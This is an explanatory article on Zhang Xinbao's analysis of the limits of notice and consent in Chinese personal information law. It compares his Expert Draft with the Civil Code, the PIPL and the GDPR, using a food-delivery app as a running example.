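# Zhang Xinbao on the Limits of Notice and Consent in Collecting Personal Information

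## Zhang Xinbao and the consent rule in Chinese law

Zhang Xinbao (张新宝, born 1961) is a Chinese scholar of civil law, which governs dealings between private persons, and a professor at the law school of Renmin University of China in Beijing. One of his main fields is tort law, which determines when one person must compensate another for harm. He studied American tort law at Syracuse University from 1991 to 1993 and worked at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences before moving to Renmin in 2002. VIAF's *Zhang, Xinbao*, an entry in an international library catalogue, lists books by him on privacy, reputation and wrongs committed over the internet. He was also lead expert of "Important Legislative Questions for Internet Security", a research project funded by China's National Social Science Fund. The project's output included Zhang and Ge's *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion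 Draft)* (2019), a complete proposed statute that he wrote with Ge Xin as a reference for the legislature. This Expert Draft was a scholars' proposal and never an official bill.

Much of Zhang's writing on personal information concerns the rule of notice and consent (告知同意, also translated "informed consent"). Under this rule, anyone who collects personal information must first tell the person what will happen to it and get their agreement. Zhang accepts the rule but asks how far it should apply.

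### The rule in an everyday case

Suppose a food-delivery app asks a new user for her phone number. The number is personal information, which the Expert Draft defines as recorded information that identifies a natural person, alone or combined with other information. The user is the information subject. The company that runs the app is the handler, because it decides why and how to process the number.

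Before the company takes the number, China's Cybersecurity Law requires it to tell her the purpose, method and scope of the collection. The purpose is to let the courier reach her at the door, the method is to store the number and show it to the courier, and the scope is the number but not her contact list. Zhang and Ge would also require the company to tell her who it is, how long it will keep the number, what happens if she refuses, and how she can later have the number corrected or deleted. She then has to agree. Under their draft, she does this by a clear statement or act, and silence does not ordinarily count.

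Her agreement covers only what the notice described. If the company later wants to pass the number to a lender that wants to sell her a loan, it has to ask her again, because the notice didn't mention that use. Under this rule, which lawyers call purpose limitation, the handler may use the information only for the stated purpose or one reasonably connected with it. Where the law requires consent, collecting information without it is a breach even if no harm follows. An app that reads the number off her phone without asking has broken the rule as soon as it does so.

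Consent is not enough under the Chinese statutes, which also require collection to be lawful, proper and necessary. A flashlight app that gets a user's consent to read her contacts still fails the necessity requirement. In November 2018 the China Consumers Association reported that 91 of the 100 apps it tested collected too much data, most often location, contact lists and phone numbers, so missing consent was not the only problem in practice.

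Requiring consent is usually justified as a way to give people control over their information. Gao Fuping (高富平, 2018), in *个人信息保护* ("Personal Information Protection"), traces this idea of control to two sources. In Europe it is based on human dignity, the principle that a person should not be a mere object of somebody else's data processing. In the United States it is based on individual freedom, and the political scientist Alan Westin defined privacy there in 1967 as the claim of individuals, groups or institutions to decide when, how and how far information about them reaches others.

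Gao argues that neither the European nor the American tradition requires consent in every case. In its 1983 judgment on the national census, the German Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination" but held that the right was not absolute. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data. American federal law has no general rule requiring companies to get consent to collect it.

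### Chinese law as it stood in 2019

China had no single statute on personal information in 2019. Moriconi (2019), in *Recent Evolution of the Personal Privacy Legal Protection*, described the framework as a fragmented collection of widely varying laws and regulations. It began on 28 December 2012, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, issued a decision on protecting information online. Under the decision, the state protects electronic information that can identify citizens or that concerns their privacy.

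Two statutes then set out the consent rule for businesses. Article 29 of the Consumer Protection Law, as revised in 2013, requires businesses to state the purpose, method and scope of collection and to obtain the consumer's consent. Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force from June 2017, imposes nearly the same duty on "network operators", a term broad enough to cover almost any company with an app or a website.

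Neither article offers an alternative to consent, and Zhang set out to fill that gap. It is easy to miss because both provisions look like ordinary consumer protection. European law lets the company behind the delivery app use a customer's address because it cannot perform the contract without it. Article 41 gave a Chinese company no such ground, so it had to ask permission to use the address for the delivery the customer had just ordered. That is only a nuisance for a delivery company, but it is a much bigger problem for a firm that gathers names from public web pages, which would have to find every person on those pages and ask.

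Gao called China the only country in the world whose legislation made consent a general requirement for collecting personal information. He bases this sweeping claim mainly on European and American law, but Chinese law does differ from both. Scholars had already begun to object to the requirement. Gao cites a 2016 article by Ren Longlong, who denied that consent was what justified processing, and notes that some wanted to let people opt out instead of asking everyone to opt in.

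The authorities enforced the rule. In July 2015 the Shanghai market regulator fined Bingheng, a financial information company, 500,000 yuan for unlawfully collecting and using consumers' information. In June 2017 the central bank's Ningbo branch fined a branch of Minsheng Bank 530,000 yuan for looking up personal information without consent. A lack of consent could also help establish a crime, because the Supreme People's Court and the national prosecutor's office had tied the offence of infringing citizens' personal information to breaches of these laws. Prosecutors charged 5,271 people with that offence in 2018, a fifth more than the year before.

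Private claimants were less successful. In the best-known case, Zhu Ye sued the search company Baidu for tracking her browsing with cookies and showing her advertisements based on it. The court of first instance found for her because she had not expressly agreed and Baidu had done too little to alert her. The appeal court reversed, holding that the cookie records were not personal information and that implied consent was lawful anyway. Under a 2014 Supreme People's Court interpretation, a person could recover when somebody harmed her by publishing her private details online; on Gao's reading, use without consent was not enough. Zhang (張新寶, 2019), in *《民法總則》個人資訊保護條文研究*, a study of the civil-law clause on personal information, also describes criminal law as having moved ahead while civil claims had yet to show much effect.

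Zhang was studying Article 111 of the General Provisions of the Civil Law, which the legislature passed in 2017. Zhou Hanhua (周汉华, 2020), in *个人信息保护的法律定位* ("The Legal Position of Personal Information Protection"), recounts that the first draft, of June 2016, had nothing on personal information. That August, a school-leaver named Xu Yuyu died after telephone fraudsters who had her details took her university fees. The second draft, in November, included a clause on personal information.

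Article 111 requires anyone who needs another person's information to obtain it "lawfully" and keep it secure, and forbids unlawful collection, use, sale and publication. It does not use the word "consent". Cao Bo (曹博), in *论个人信息保护中责任规则与财产规则的竞争及协调*, sees this as a partial correction. He borrows the distinction between property rules and liability rules from two American scholars, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. Under a property rule, nobody may take a thing without its holder's consent, at a price the holder sets. Under a liability rule, others may take it without asking if they pay a price that someone else sets objectively. Cao argues that the older Chinese statutes had applied a property rule to personal information, and that business practice had widely departed from it.

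Still, "lawfully" gave companies little freedom, because the other statutes determined what was lawful, and they required traders and network operators to obtain consent. In 2019, neither Article 29, Article 41 nor Article 111 explicitly provided another ground for collecting personal information.

### Two pillars and three sides

In the foreword to the Expert Draft, Zhang and Ge base the whole text on the slogan "strengthening two pillars, balancing three sides". The two pillars to be strengthened are the protection of sensitive personal information and the use of ordinary personal information. The three sides to be balanced are information subjects, information businesses and state bodies.

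Sensitive information, such as fingerprints or medical records, is information whose leak or misuse can easily damage a person's dignity, safety or property. All other identifying information is ordinary. The distinction is meant to replace a single, middling level of protection for both. Under the Expert Draft, for example, a business may publish ordinary but not sensitive personal information without the subject's written consent for academic research or statistics in the public interest, if readers cannot identify particular people from it. A business also may not collect people's sensitive information to profile them automatically unless they agree or the law allows it.

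Zhang's weighing of interests began before 2019. In 2015 Zhang published an article in *China Legal Science* on the move from privacy to personal information. A year later, *中國大陸消費者個人資訊保護研究* (張新寶 and 葛鑫, 2016), a survey of consumer protection in mainland China, recommended a new balance between the interests of businesses and those of consumers. These are two of the three sides in the Expert Draft, which adds the state. The state's role there goes beyond arbitrating between the other two, since government departments hold enormous files of their own and the draft gives them a separate chapter of duties.

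In a later article, *論個人資訊權益的構造* ("On the Structure of Personal Information Rights and Interests"), Zhang identifies the individual's interests as dignity, safety of person and property, and freedom and secrecy of communication, but not a property interest in the information. The right to consent or refuse protects these interests, alongside rights to see, correct and delete the information. Businesses get a property interest in data they have processed lawfully, though the individual keeps some control over the data until the business anonymises it. State bodies get no property interest and, in Zhang's view, should open their data to the public.

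This commits Zhang to a more awkward position than the slogan suggests. Gao frees up ordinary information by, roughly, denying that people have a claim to control it. He regards information about a person as a public resource and argues that its use should not depend on the individual's decision, because society needs to be able to identify its members. Zhang cannot argue this, because his study of Article 111 treats the individual's stake as a personality right or interest, which protects the person and not her assets. He also gives it a "dominant character", meaning that the holder has some command over the information. If that is so, every use without consent overrides somebody, and Zhang must justify each one. An appeal to "balance" is not enough, because the three-sided formula identifies the parties without settling whose interest should prevail when, for example, a company would like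 to reuse an ordinary phone number and its owner would rather it did not.

The Expert Draft's provisions are also more cautious than its foreword. Article 16 keeps prior consent as the general principle for all personal information, including ordinary information, unless laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise. How much the second pillar loosens the consent requirement therefore depends on those exceptions.

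Then there is the line between the pillars, which looks to me like the weakest part of the scheme.

Peng Chengxin and Yang Siyi (彭诚信 and 杨思益, 2020), in *论数据、信息与隐私的权利层次与体系建构*, object that privacy law already covers sensitive information, so making it a separate class only blurs the line between the two. They would use the "sensitive" label as a rough guide for companies and leave the decision to the courts. They give the example of a phone number, which is usually ordinary information that people share freely but may be private if someone keeps it for family calls.

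One of the cases they discuss is even harder for Zhang. A friend booked Pang Lipeng a flight with China Eastern Airlines and left the friend's own number as the contact, but Pang still received a text about a cancelled flight. The court accepted that a name and a phone number had not traditionally been private, but held that together with an itinerary they deserved protection as privacy, because big data had made such details much easier to match. Each item on its own would fall under the second pillar, where Zhang wants more use, but that use brings the items together.

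The difficulty remained after the Expert Draft. In *敏感个人信息的概念界定与要素判断*, Wang Yuan (王苑, 2022) examines the definition of sensitive information in the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), the statute China eventually passed, and finds no clear standard for what counts as sensitive. She proposes weighing five factors: the person, the handler, third parties, the nature of the information and the purpose of the processing. This may well be more accurate than a fixed list, but a company then has to weigh the factors before it knows which rules apply.

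### Works and statutes, 2015–2024

China adopted two major statutes, the Civil Code and the PIPL, between Zhang's 2019 proposals and his article on AI. Cheng Xiao (程啸, 2020) gives the Civil Code's adoption date in *论我国民法典中的个人信息合理使用制度*, and Wang Liming (王利明) gives the PIPL's dates in *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用*.

- 2015: Zhang's article in *China Legal Science* on the move from privacy to personal information
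- September 2016: Zhang and Ge's article on consumers' personal information
- November 2016: Cybersecurity Law (in force June 2017)
- 2017: General Provisions of the Civil Law
- February 2019: Zhang's study of Article 111
- 2019: the Expert Draft, with Ge Xin
- 2019: Zhang's article in *Comparative Law Studies* on the limits of notice and consent
- 28 May 2020: Civil Code
- 20 August 2021: PIPL (in force 1 November 2021)
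- 2021: Zhang's article on the structure of personal information rights and interests
- 2024: Zhang (张新宝, 2024), *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*, in *China Legal Science*, on personal information in AI training data

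## Where notice and consent work and where they fail

Zhang published his article on the limits of notice and consent in 2019, the same year as the Expert Draft. The draft gives rules without reasons, so the following argument is a rough reconstruction from those rules, not a summary of the article. A person takes part in the processing of her information mainly by agreeing or refusing. Her agreement counts only if she knew what she was agreeing to and could have said no. If either condition fails, her click gives the company no legal basis, and the company must ask again properly or find another basis. Only this last step was unorthodox under the Chinese statutes of the time.

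### What valid consent requires

In Article 31 of their draft, Zhang and Ge would let companies give notice in a user agreement, a privacy policy or a message that appears at the moment of collection. A company must disclose basics such as purpose and storage period, as well as whether it may use the information for automated decisions, pass it to others, send it abroad or use it in de-identified form. It must also point out which information is sensitive, notify a child's guardian as far as possible, and name the source of any information it got from somebody else.

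When a company must give notice depends on where it gets the information. If it asks the customer directly, it must give notice before collecting anything. If it gets her details elsewhere, it must give notice within a reasonable period of up to a month afterwards, or by the time it first contacts her if it wants the details for contacting her. This delay is hard to reconcile with Article 16, which requires consent before processing. A firm that buys a list of phone numbers cannot obtain prior consent with a notice it sends three weeks later. The seller may have obtained consent, since Article 36 requires it for passing information on. If not, the buyer needs another legal basis.

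Under Article 33, consent is invalid if the company has in fact taken away the customer's ability to refuse. It is also invalid if the company obtains it through blanket clauses that do not reflect what the company will do with the information, or makes it a condition of the contract and then processes more information than the contract needs. The same applies if the company mixes the request for consent with other terms without marking it clearly or offering a separate choice.

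Such consent is void rather than merely open to challenge, and the difference matters. Lu Qing (陆青, 2019), in *个人信息保护中"同意"规则的规范构造*, treats consent as a declaration of intent, the kind of act by which people make contracts. Cheng Xiao (程啸, 2021), in *论个人信息处理中的个人同意*, objects that this would bring in contract rules that don't fit consent. For example, a customer whom the company had tricked would have to set her consent aside before a deadline. Cheng argues that consent only makes lawful what would otherwise intrude on a person's interests, so defective consent never has any effect, and the person can withdraw valid consent at any time without giving a reason. Article 33 produces the result Cheng wants under either theory.

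Article 14 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* later combined much of this into a single requirement that consent be voluntary, explicit and fully informed. Cheng adds that the person must have the capacity to consent, which starts at fourteen rather than at the age for making contracts.

### One button for everything

Suppose the food-delivery app changes its sign-up screen. A new customer must now enter her phone number, address and date of birth, let the app read her contact list, and scan her face for future logins. The notice gives one purpose for all of it, "providing and improving our services". She cannot order without pressing the only button, "Agree".

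The company needs her phone number and address to deliver the food, so under the draft it could rely on the contract and would not need her consent. Lu reaches the same result. Assuming the order requires none of the other information, her consent to its collection is void because the company made that information a condition of ordering. Her consent would be void even if she could order without agreeing, because the purpose is too general to describe any actual use and the single button gives her no separate choice about the face scan or the contacts. She could then ask the company to delete the extra information under Article 44.

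A Chinese court would now treat the face scan in much the same way. Cheng cites a Supreme People's Court interpretation under which a company cannot rely on consent if it demanded face data for a service that did not need it, or bundled the request with other authorisations. The PIPL also requires "separate consent" for five kinds of processing, including that of sensitive information. Cheng says the PIPL introduced separate consent, which did not exist in earlier Chinese legislation. The stand-alone choice in Article 33 looks like a forerunner, though regulators were already considering the idea. Duan, Cai and He (2019), in *透明和控制*, describe a February 2019 draft national standard that would have stopped companies from bundling an app's functions to get blanket consent.

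But the last paragraph of Article 33 weakens this protection. Even without effective consent, a person who provides her information is treated as having consented to its collection if providing it was reasonable in the circumstances. This is sensible in some cases, such as when a customer phones a restaurant and leaves her number for a call back, because she does not want to hear a privacy policy first.

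Applied to the sign-up screen, the paragraph does not justify collecting the contact list, because the app read the list and the customer did not provide it. But she typed her date of birth into a compulsory field, which was reasonable because she wanted dinner. Read literally, the paragraph restores the consent that the same article has just voided, for one of the practices the article is supposed to stop. The inferred consent covers only collection, so the company would have her date of birth on file but would still have trouble justifying birthday advertisements.

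A court could limit the damage by refusing to call an act reasonable when the person could not withhold the information. It could also apply the paragraph only to information that the transaction needs, but the contract already covers most of those cases, so the paragraph would add little. As drafted, the paragraph weakens the rest of Article 33. The PIPL has no such provision, and Cheng reads Article 14 as excluding implied consent, pre-ticked boxes and inaction. Some scholars still want a version of the idea. *个人信用信息采集* (2024), an article on credit records, proposes allowing implied consent under certain conditions, on the ground that requiring express consent in every case has become a formality.

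### What better notice can and cannot cure

Chang, in *Information Privacy Protection in the Era of Emerging Technologies*, finds that notice and consent rests on the idea of individual control and also on the idea that people and companies in a free market will eventually strike a balance between privacy and use. Critics have attacked both ideas on grounds that were familiar well before 2019. These criticisms are not Zhang's own, but several provisions of the draft respond to them.

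The best-known complaint is that nobody reads the notices. Fan Wei (范为, 2016), in *大数据时代个人信息保护的路径重构*, cites research estimating that it would take 244 hours, or about forty minutes a day, to read the privacy notices of the online services one person uses in a year. Fan attributes the notices' length partly to the law itself, because information passes through many hands and companies cannot foresee every use, so they write long documents to be safe.

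Tseng, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *個人資料授權在知情同意機制的優化研究*, tested whether the design of a consent document affects how long people spend on it and how well they understand it. They took the document from MyData, a Taiwanese government platform through which people download their own records and apply for services, and made four versions that varied in length and visual presentation. They tested these on 411 participants between October and December 2021. The version made a difference, but most participants skimmed long passages of legal or technical language. The researchers recommend combining icons with text to reduce "consent fatigue". This was a quasi-experiment with one public body's document, so it is weak evidence about how people treat a shopping app, where they probably read less.

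Better notices would therefore solve only part of this problem, because they make each document easier to read but do not reduce the number of documents. A redesign that cut Fan's figure by three quarters would still leave 61 hours of reading a year. Article 31 also makes notices harder to shorten, since covering its eight headings takes a long text even in plain language. Asking people for consent less often looks more promising than improving how each request is written.

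Users' lack of power to refuse is a different problem, which notice does not solve even when they read and understand every word. Cheng describes their options as staying or leaving, and leaving gets harder as more of life moves online. Article 33 is a better answer because it puts the burden on the company, though somebody still has to enforce it.

Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Chinese Internet Users' Perceptions of, and Online Platforms' Compliance with*, the PIPL, suggest that users are poorly placed to do so. They compared the privacy policies of 13 popular platforms, among them WeChat, Taobao and Douyin, before and after the law took effect. They also interviewed 30 users and asked them to look for breaches. The later policies still made consent inconvenient to withdraw and did not adequately separate the requests that need separate consent. Interviewees could recognise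 eavesdropping by apps and excessive collection, but they struggled to spot faults in how platforms asked for separate consent. Thirty interviews cannot show how common these difficulties are nationally, and privacy policies do not show everything platforms do. Even so, users who cannot tell when their rights are being breached will depend on regulators, who do sometimes act. In July 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan for excessive collection and unlawful processing.

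Zhang has also suggested a market remedy, under the slogan "free for most, paid for some" (普遍免费+个别付费). Most users would get a service free in exchange for their information, and those who objected could pay instead. This would give those who can afford it a real way to refuse. Cheng knows of no country that has adopted such a scheme, and he doubts that a person could still withdraw her consent at any time once she had traded it for a service.

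Consent works even less well when a company gets information from third parties. In the sign-up example, the contact list holds the names and numbers of the customer's friends, who are the information subjects but have not been asked. Fan argues more broadly that people often do not know their information is being collected, so they cannot exercise their rights against the first collector, let alone a data broker they have never dealt with. Article 31 requires a notice within a month, which lets a person object afterwards. This is of some use if one identifiable company has her number, but consent is the wrong tool if forty companies have it and she gets forty notices.

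Even a well-drafted notice also cannot describe later uses that nobody had thought of when the data was collected. A company that tries to include them with a broad phrase such as "research and product development" risks writing the kind of blanket clause that Article 33 voids. It can instead go back and ask for consent, which works when it can still reach people and the new use is valuable enough to justify the effort.

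Zhang and Ge's Article 34 lets a company treat a customer as consenting to a changed purpose until she refuses, provided that the change does not significantly increase the effect on her interests, that she has an easy way to refuse, and that the information is not sensitive. Feng Kai (冯恺), in a study of "opt-out" rules, explains that such arrangements move the burden of acting from the company to the individual, that scholars disagree about whether they amount to consent, and that companies often give incomplete notice. Feng would accept them under strict conditions. The paragraph of Article 34 that allows this does not expressly require the company to tell the customer about the change, and a right to refuse does little for someone who doesn't know about it. It would be more candid to call the rule permission for low-risk reuse, subject to objection, than consent.

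Consent works well in a narrower set of cases, where the company deals directly with the customer, already knows what it wants the information for, and asks separately about something she can do without. For example, an app might ask to use her location to suggest nearby restaurants. If she refuses, she loses the suggestions but can still find a restaurant herself.

### Should consent stay at the centre?

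Gao Fuping would go much further than Zhang and replace individual control with social control. He sees personal information as a public resource and uses names as an example. The right to a name protects a person against impersonation, but it doesn't let her stop a stranger from having the same name. Gao also draws on the American political scientist Priscilla Regan, who argued that privacy has a collective value because one person can hardly enjoy it unless everyone has some minimum level of protection.

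The contact list shows why Regan's point is a serious problem for anyone who relies on consent. Two people may share a name, but it does not follow that a company may compile what either of them buys, so the argument about names is not enough to support Gao's position. Zhang can agree with Gao that control is not absolute and still keep consent as the starting point, because he treats the individual's stake as a personality interest. He can also ask who represents society when a company wants the data. Without a regulator or a court to decide, social control may in practice mean control by whoever holds the data.

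Fan proposes instead to judge processing by context and risk. He draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that later uses of information should respect the setting in which a person gave it, and on a 2015 American bill, the draft Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act. The bill let companies process information in ways that were reasonable in context. If a use was not reasonable, the company had to assess the privacy risk and reduce it, for instance by giving people more control. Fan admits that the bill left "reasonable" vague. He also points out that its test was circular, because it required a risk assessment only after a use was found unreasonable, but one needs to know the risk to make that finding. Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东, 2018), in *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路*, likewise favours a contextual approach, public regulation of risk, and a revived role for consumer law.

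Zhang has already borrowed from this approach. Article 27 of the draft requires a risk assessment before a company processes large amounts of sensitive information, children's information or information for automated decisions, and Article 34 depends on how much a new purpose affects the person. He has a good reason not to rely on risk alone, because the company does the assessing. The failings that Zhou and colleagues found after the PIPL included the absence of risk assessments for sensitive information. Platforms may have carried out assessments that they did not mention in their policies, but the finding gives little reason to drop consent and trust the assessments instead.

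Ma Xinyan and Huang Shun (马新彦 and 黄舜, 2024), in *论知情同意在个人信息保护规范中的属性*, defend consent as the basic principle of personal information protection. They place it, as a legal principle, between the values of dignity and freedom and the detailed rules, and rank it above the field's other principles. Xu Lizhi (徐丽枝, 2017) defends consent more modestly in *个人信息处理中同意原则适用的困境与破解思路*. Xu concedes that consent is costly and often ineffective, but argues that this does not make it unjustified. Xu concludes that the law must define the scope of consent and that a specialised government department must supervise processing from start to finish.

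Zhang can share Xu's position more easily than Ma and Huang's. Ma and Huang need not object to other legal bases as such, since a principle can have exceptions. But their ranking of consent above all other principles is harder to accept, because necessity overrides consent in the case of the flashlight app. Zhang and Ge do not rank consent above necessity.

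## The exceptions and other legal bases he proposed

Article 16 of Zhang and Ge's Expert Draft requires consent unless the law provides otherwise. Under Article 30, a company must have a specific purpose and meet one of six conditions. The first is consent, and meeting any of the other five removes the need for it.

None of the five treats sensitive information differently from ordinary information, which is odd in a draft built on that distinction. Article 21 gives sensitive information special protection and bans its collection where other laws forbid it, but under Article 30 alone, a company can use a medical record without consent on the same terms as a phone number.

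### The six grounds for companies

Consent remains the legal basis for services the customer can do without, such as restaurant suggestions based on her location. Under Article 44, she can withdraw consent and ask the company to delete her information, unless a law requires the company to keep it.

The contract ground covers what a company needs to make or carry out a contract, such as a customer's delivery address, but not her date of birth. Its weakness is that the company writes the contract, so an app that calls its service "personalised dining" could argue that it needs her whole order history. China's Personal Information Security Specification, a non-binding standard that regulators use to assess companies, has a similar exception in its 2020 version. Paulger and Dorwart (2022), in *China Status of Consent for Processing Personal Data*, note that a privacy policy does not count as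 a contract for that exception. Article 30 does not exclude privacy policies in this way.

A company may also use personal information to protect someone's major personal or property interests if it truly needs the information and consent is hard to obtain. Cheng, writing about the Civil Code, gives the example of doctors who need the medical history of a suddenly and dangerously ill patient when neither he nor his relatives can consent. Zhang and Ge's version also covers protecting people other than the person the information is about, so a company might use one customer's details to stop a serious fraud on another.

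The fourth ground covers published information. If a restaurant owner puts her mobile number on her own web page, a directory may list it. It also covers information that others have lawfully made public, such as a name in a court judgment. In both cases the company must stay within a "reasonable scope", and Chinese scholars have since debated at length what that means.

Statutory duties come fifth. Zhao Hong (赵宏, 2022) gives two examples in *告知同意在政府履职行为中的适用与限制*, an article on consent and the state. Hotels must register their guests, and banks must verify their customers' identities. A guest's refusal does not release the hotel from its duty. Only laws and administrative regulations can create such a duty, so a company cannot write one into its own rules.

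Finally, a company may carry out a lawful order from an administrative department. For example, if a regulator investigating food poisoning orders the app's operator to hand over the names of everyone who ordered a certain dish, the operator may comply. Under Article 70, the regulator must have a legal basis, follow a strict internal approval procedure and make the request in writing, and it must normally notify the customers.

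### When a company need not give notice

A company that relies on one of these grounds does not need consent, but Article 31 still requires it to notify the person, such as the customer whose address it uses for the delivery. Article 32 sets out separate exemptions from notice, each "within the limits of necessity". A company need not give notice if people already know, or if notice might harm the public interest or seriously interfere with a government department's work. Other laws can add further exemptions. The remaining two exemptions cover information that a company gets from a source other than the person, and apply if the information is lawfully public or if notifying people would be extremely costly.

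Zhang and Ge do not define "extremely high" cost, or say whether to measure it per person or in total. If the total counts, the exemption favours the largest collectors, because a firm with two hundred million people on its list would not have to write to them but a firm with two hundred would. Weighing the cost against the risk to the people on the list would avoid this. Even with the exemption, a firm still needs a ground under Article 30 for the collection to be lawful.

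The exception for published information is the most generous to companies, because they need neither consent nor notice. The restaurant owner's number may end up in a dozen databases without her knowledge. Article 13 gives her a right to refuse, but she has no occasion to use it if she doesn't know who has her number. Article 14 requires companies to publish their processing rules, but this helps her only if she already knows which companies' rules to read.

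The PIPL also treats exemptions from notice and from consent separately. Zhao points out that it has far fewer exceptions to notice, and attributes this to a practical difference between the two duties, since asking permission can block the use of information, whereas telling people hardly slows it down. Scholars disagree about whether using already published information requires notice. Zhao, citing Cheng, counts it among the cases that do not. Liu Xiaochun (刘晓春, 2022), in *已公开个人信息保护和利用的规则建构*, thinks that handlers must still give notice but can do so with a single public announcement. This would take handlers little effort, but few of the people concerned would see the announcement.

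### Changing the purpose

Article 34 lets a company that already holds information lawfully use it for a new purpose, if the change is low-risk, until the person objects. Article 17 adds that the new purpose must be reasonably connected to the old one. An app that collected addresses for deliveries could probably use them to decide where its couriers should wait. Face scans are sensitive, so the app could not reuse them in this way for any purpose.

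Feng cites a survey of direct marketing that shows how much the default matters. When companies had to ask expressly, only about 40 per cent of people agreed to marketing based on data collected from them directly, and below 20 per cent agreed when the data had been collected indirectly. Under an opt-out rule, any of the others who did nothing would count as consenting. Marketing may well fail Article 34's test, but these figures are a reason to read the test strictly. Lu rejects both a general rule letting companies infer consent to the use of ordinary information and a requirement of express consent for everything.

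The PIPL is stricter. Its Article 14 requires fresh consent when the purpose, method or type of information changes. Zhao reads the statute as barring any use beyond the original purpose without new consent, and explains this as a guard against "function creep", in which a handler quietly extends a use that people once accepted. The GDPR is more flexible and allows some further uses, depending on the link between the original and new purposes, the relationship in which the person gave the information, its nature, the likely consequences, and safeguards such as encryption. Article 34 is closer to the GDPR's test than to the PIPL, though it includes fewer factors and adds a right to refuse.

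### Government departments

For government departments, Article 62 lists necessity for statutory duties as the first legal ground and consent as the second. A department may also collect personal information to protect major interests when consent is hard to obtain, or for statistics and research in the public interest. Other laws and regulations can add grounds, but the department must always act within its statutory powers. The article includes no ground for contracts or published information, so a department that wants to collect people's public posts has to show that its duties require it.

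Article 63 requires government departments to give notice and to say whether the person is legally required to supply the information. The exemptions in Article 64 largely match those for companies, including one for indirect collection when giving notice would cost too much. Article 65 repeats Article 33's rule that consent is invalid if people could not refuse, and its loophole for information they reasonably handed over. The loophole is more troubling when a government department collects the information, because people tend to fill in every field on its forms.

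Zhao accepts that the state needs an exemption from consent and gives three reasons. Private control over information has to yield to pressing public interests. Consent given to an authority is rarely free. And if the police had to ask a suspect for permission, the suspect would have time to destroy the evidence. But without consent, people lose most of their control, so something else has to restrain the state.

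Zhao looks for that restraint mainly in the word "necessary". Sometimes a statute expressly authorises the collection, as when criminal procedure law lets investigators take fingerprints. Sometimes the task is impossible without it, as when police stop and question a suspect. The hard cases arise when personal information is only one of several possible tools. Zhao's examples are facial recognition and the health codes that the government and private companies developed together during the Covid-19 pandemic. An abstract appeal to the public interest sets no limit in such cases, so Zhao wants the authority to specify the interest and give reasons.

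The PIPL already contains some limits. Images from cameras in public places may be used only for public security unless the person separately consents to another use, and sensitive information requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict protection. Zhao is less satisfied with the rule on notice, which lets an authority withhold notice if giving it would impede its duties and leaves that judgment largely to the authority. Zhang and Ge's Article 64 sets a somewhat higher bar, allowing an authority to withhold notice only if giving it would threaten a "grave negative influence" on those duties.

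Zhao ends by recommending that authorities still seek consent where they can, because this is the safest course. This fits poorly with the earlier point that such consent is rarely given freely. The demand for necessity and stated reasons is the stronger part of the argument, because it does not depend on whether a citizen dares to refuse.

### The draft, the Civil Code and the PIPL

Article 1035 of the Civil Code requires consent unless laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise. Article 1036 lists cases in which a person who processes information bears no civil liability. Cheng argues that Article 1036 makes the processing lawful, so regulators and prosecutors cannot punish it either, even though the article looks like only a defence to a lawsuit. Article 13 of the PIPL is closer in form to the Expert Draft, because it lists the grounds a handler needs before it starts processing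 information.

| Ground | Expert Draft | Civil Code | PIPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Arts 30(1), 62(2) | Arts 1035, 1036(1) | Art. 13(1) |
| Contract | Art. 30(2), companies only | Not listed | Art. 13(2), also covers staff management |
| Protecting interests | Arts 30(3), 62(3): major interests of anyone, if consent is hard to obtain | Art. 1036(3): the person's own lawful interests | Art. 13(4): life, health and property in an emergency; public health emergencies |
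| Published information | Art. 30(4), companies only, within a reasonable scope | Art. 1036(2): reasonable use, unless the person refuses or it harms her major interests | Arts 13(6), 27: reasonable scope, with a right to refuse; consent if the effect is major |
| Statutory duties | Arts 30(5), 62(1) | Only through other laws | Art. 13(3) |
| Administrative orders | Art. 30(6) | Only through other laws | Not listed separately |
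| Research and statistics | Art. 62(4), government only | Possibly Art. 1036(3), as a public interest | Not listed |
| News reporting | Not listed | Art. 999 | Art. 13(5) |
| Grounds in other laws | Arts 16, 62(5) | Art. 1035 | Art. 13(7) |
| General legitimate interests | None | None | None |

Some differences between the PIPL and Zhang and Ge's draft would change the outcome of cases. The PIPL's contract ground requires the individual to be a party, so it does not cover a friend's address when a customer sends that friend dinner. Its protective ground requires an emergency, while the draft requires only that consent be hard to obtain. But the PIPL also lets employers process information they need to manage staff under lawful workplace rules and collective contracts, a ground Zhang and Ge did not include.

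The overlap does not show that the legislature borrowed from Zhang. Paulger and Dorwart think that Article 13 probably follows the GDPR, which has consent, contract and legal duty among its grounds. Lu recommended a contract exception in the same year as the draft. Published information seems a better sign of influence, because the GDPR does not make it a separate ground, but it also has other possible sources. Liu finds similar rules in Canada, Singapore and South Korea, and Cheng traces the Civil Code's version to the Supreme People's Court's 2014 interpretation on online infringement, five years before the Expert Draft.

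### No general "legitimate interests" ground

Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data for its own legitimate interests or a third party's, unless the interests of the person concerned outweigh them. Liu notes that this is the most likely legal basis in Europe for search engines and commercial databases of public records. Neither the Expert Draft nor the PIPL has an equivalent.

Suppose the delivery app wants to compare customers' devices to spot stolen accounts. The thief will not consent, and the company doesn't need the check to deliver food. In Europe, it would probably rely on legitimate interests. Under the draft, it would have to argue that it was protecting other people's major property interests. That argument is plausible if a thief could drain a customer's bank account, but much less so if the loss is the price of a meal.

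Paulger and Dorwart suggest that Chinese regulators may be uneasy about letting big technology companies decide initially whether their own purposes are reasonable. This is a guess about motives, but the worry is fair. With a fixed list, the legislature weighs the interests in advance, and companies cannot add grounds that suit them. However, useful and fairly harmless processing may have no legal basis until the legislature amends the law. Zhang and Ge dealt with one such case separately in Articles 40 and 41, which let businesses use security cameras if they register them with the police and tell people that they are being recorded.

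### How far others may use published information

Article 27 of the PIPL lets a handler process published information within a "reasonable scope" unless the person clearly refuses. If the processing would have a major effect on her rights and interests, the handler must get her consent first. The Expert Draft's fourth ground contains neither protection, although the draft's general right to refuse may provide some of the same protection.

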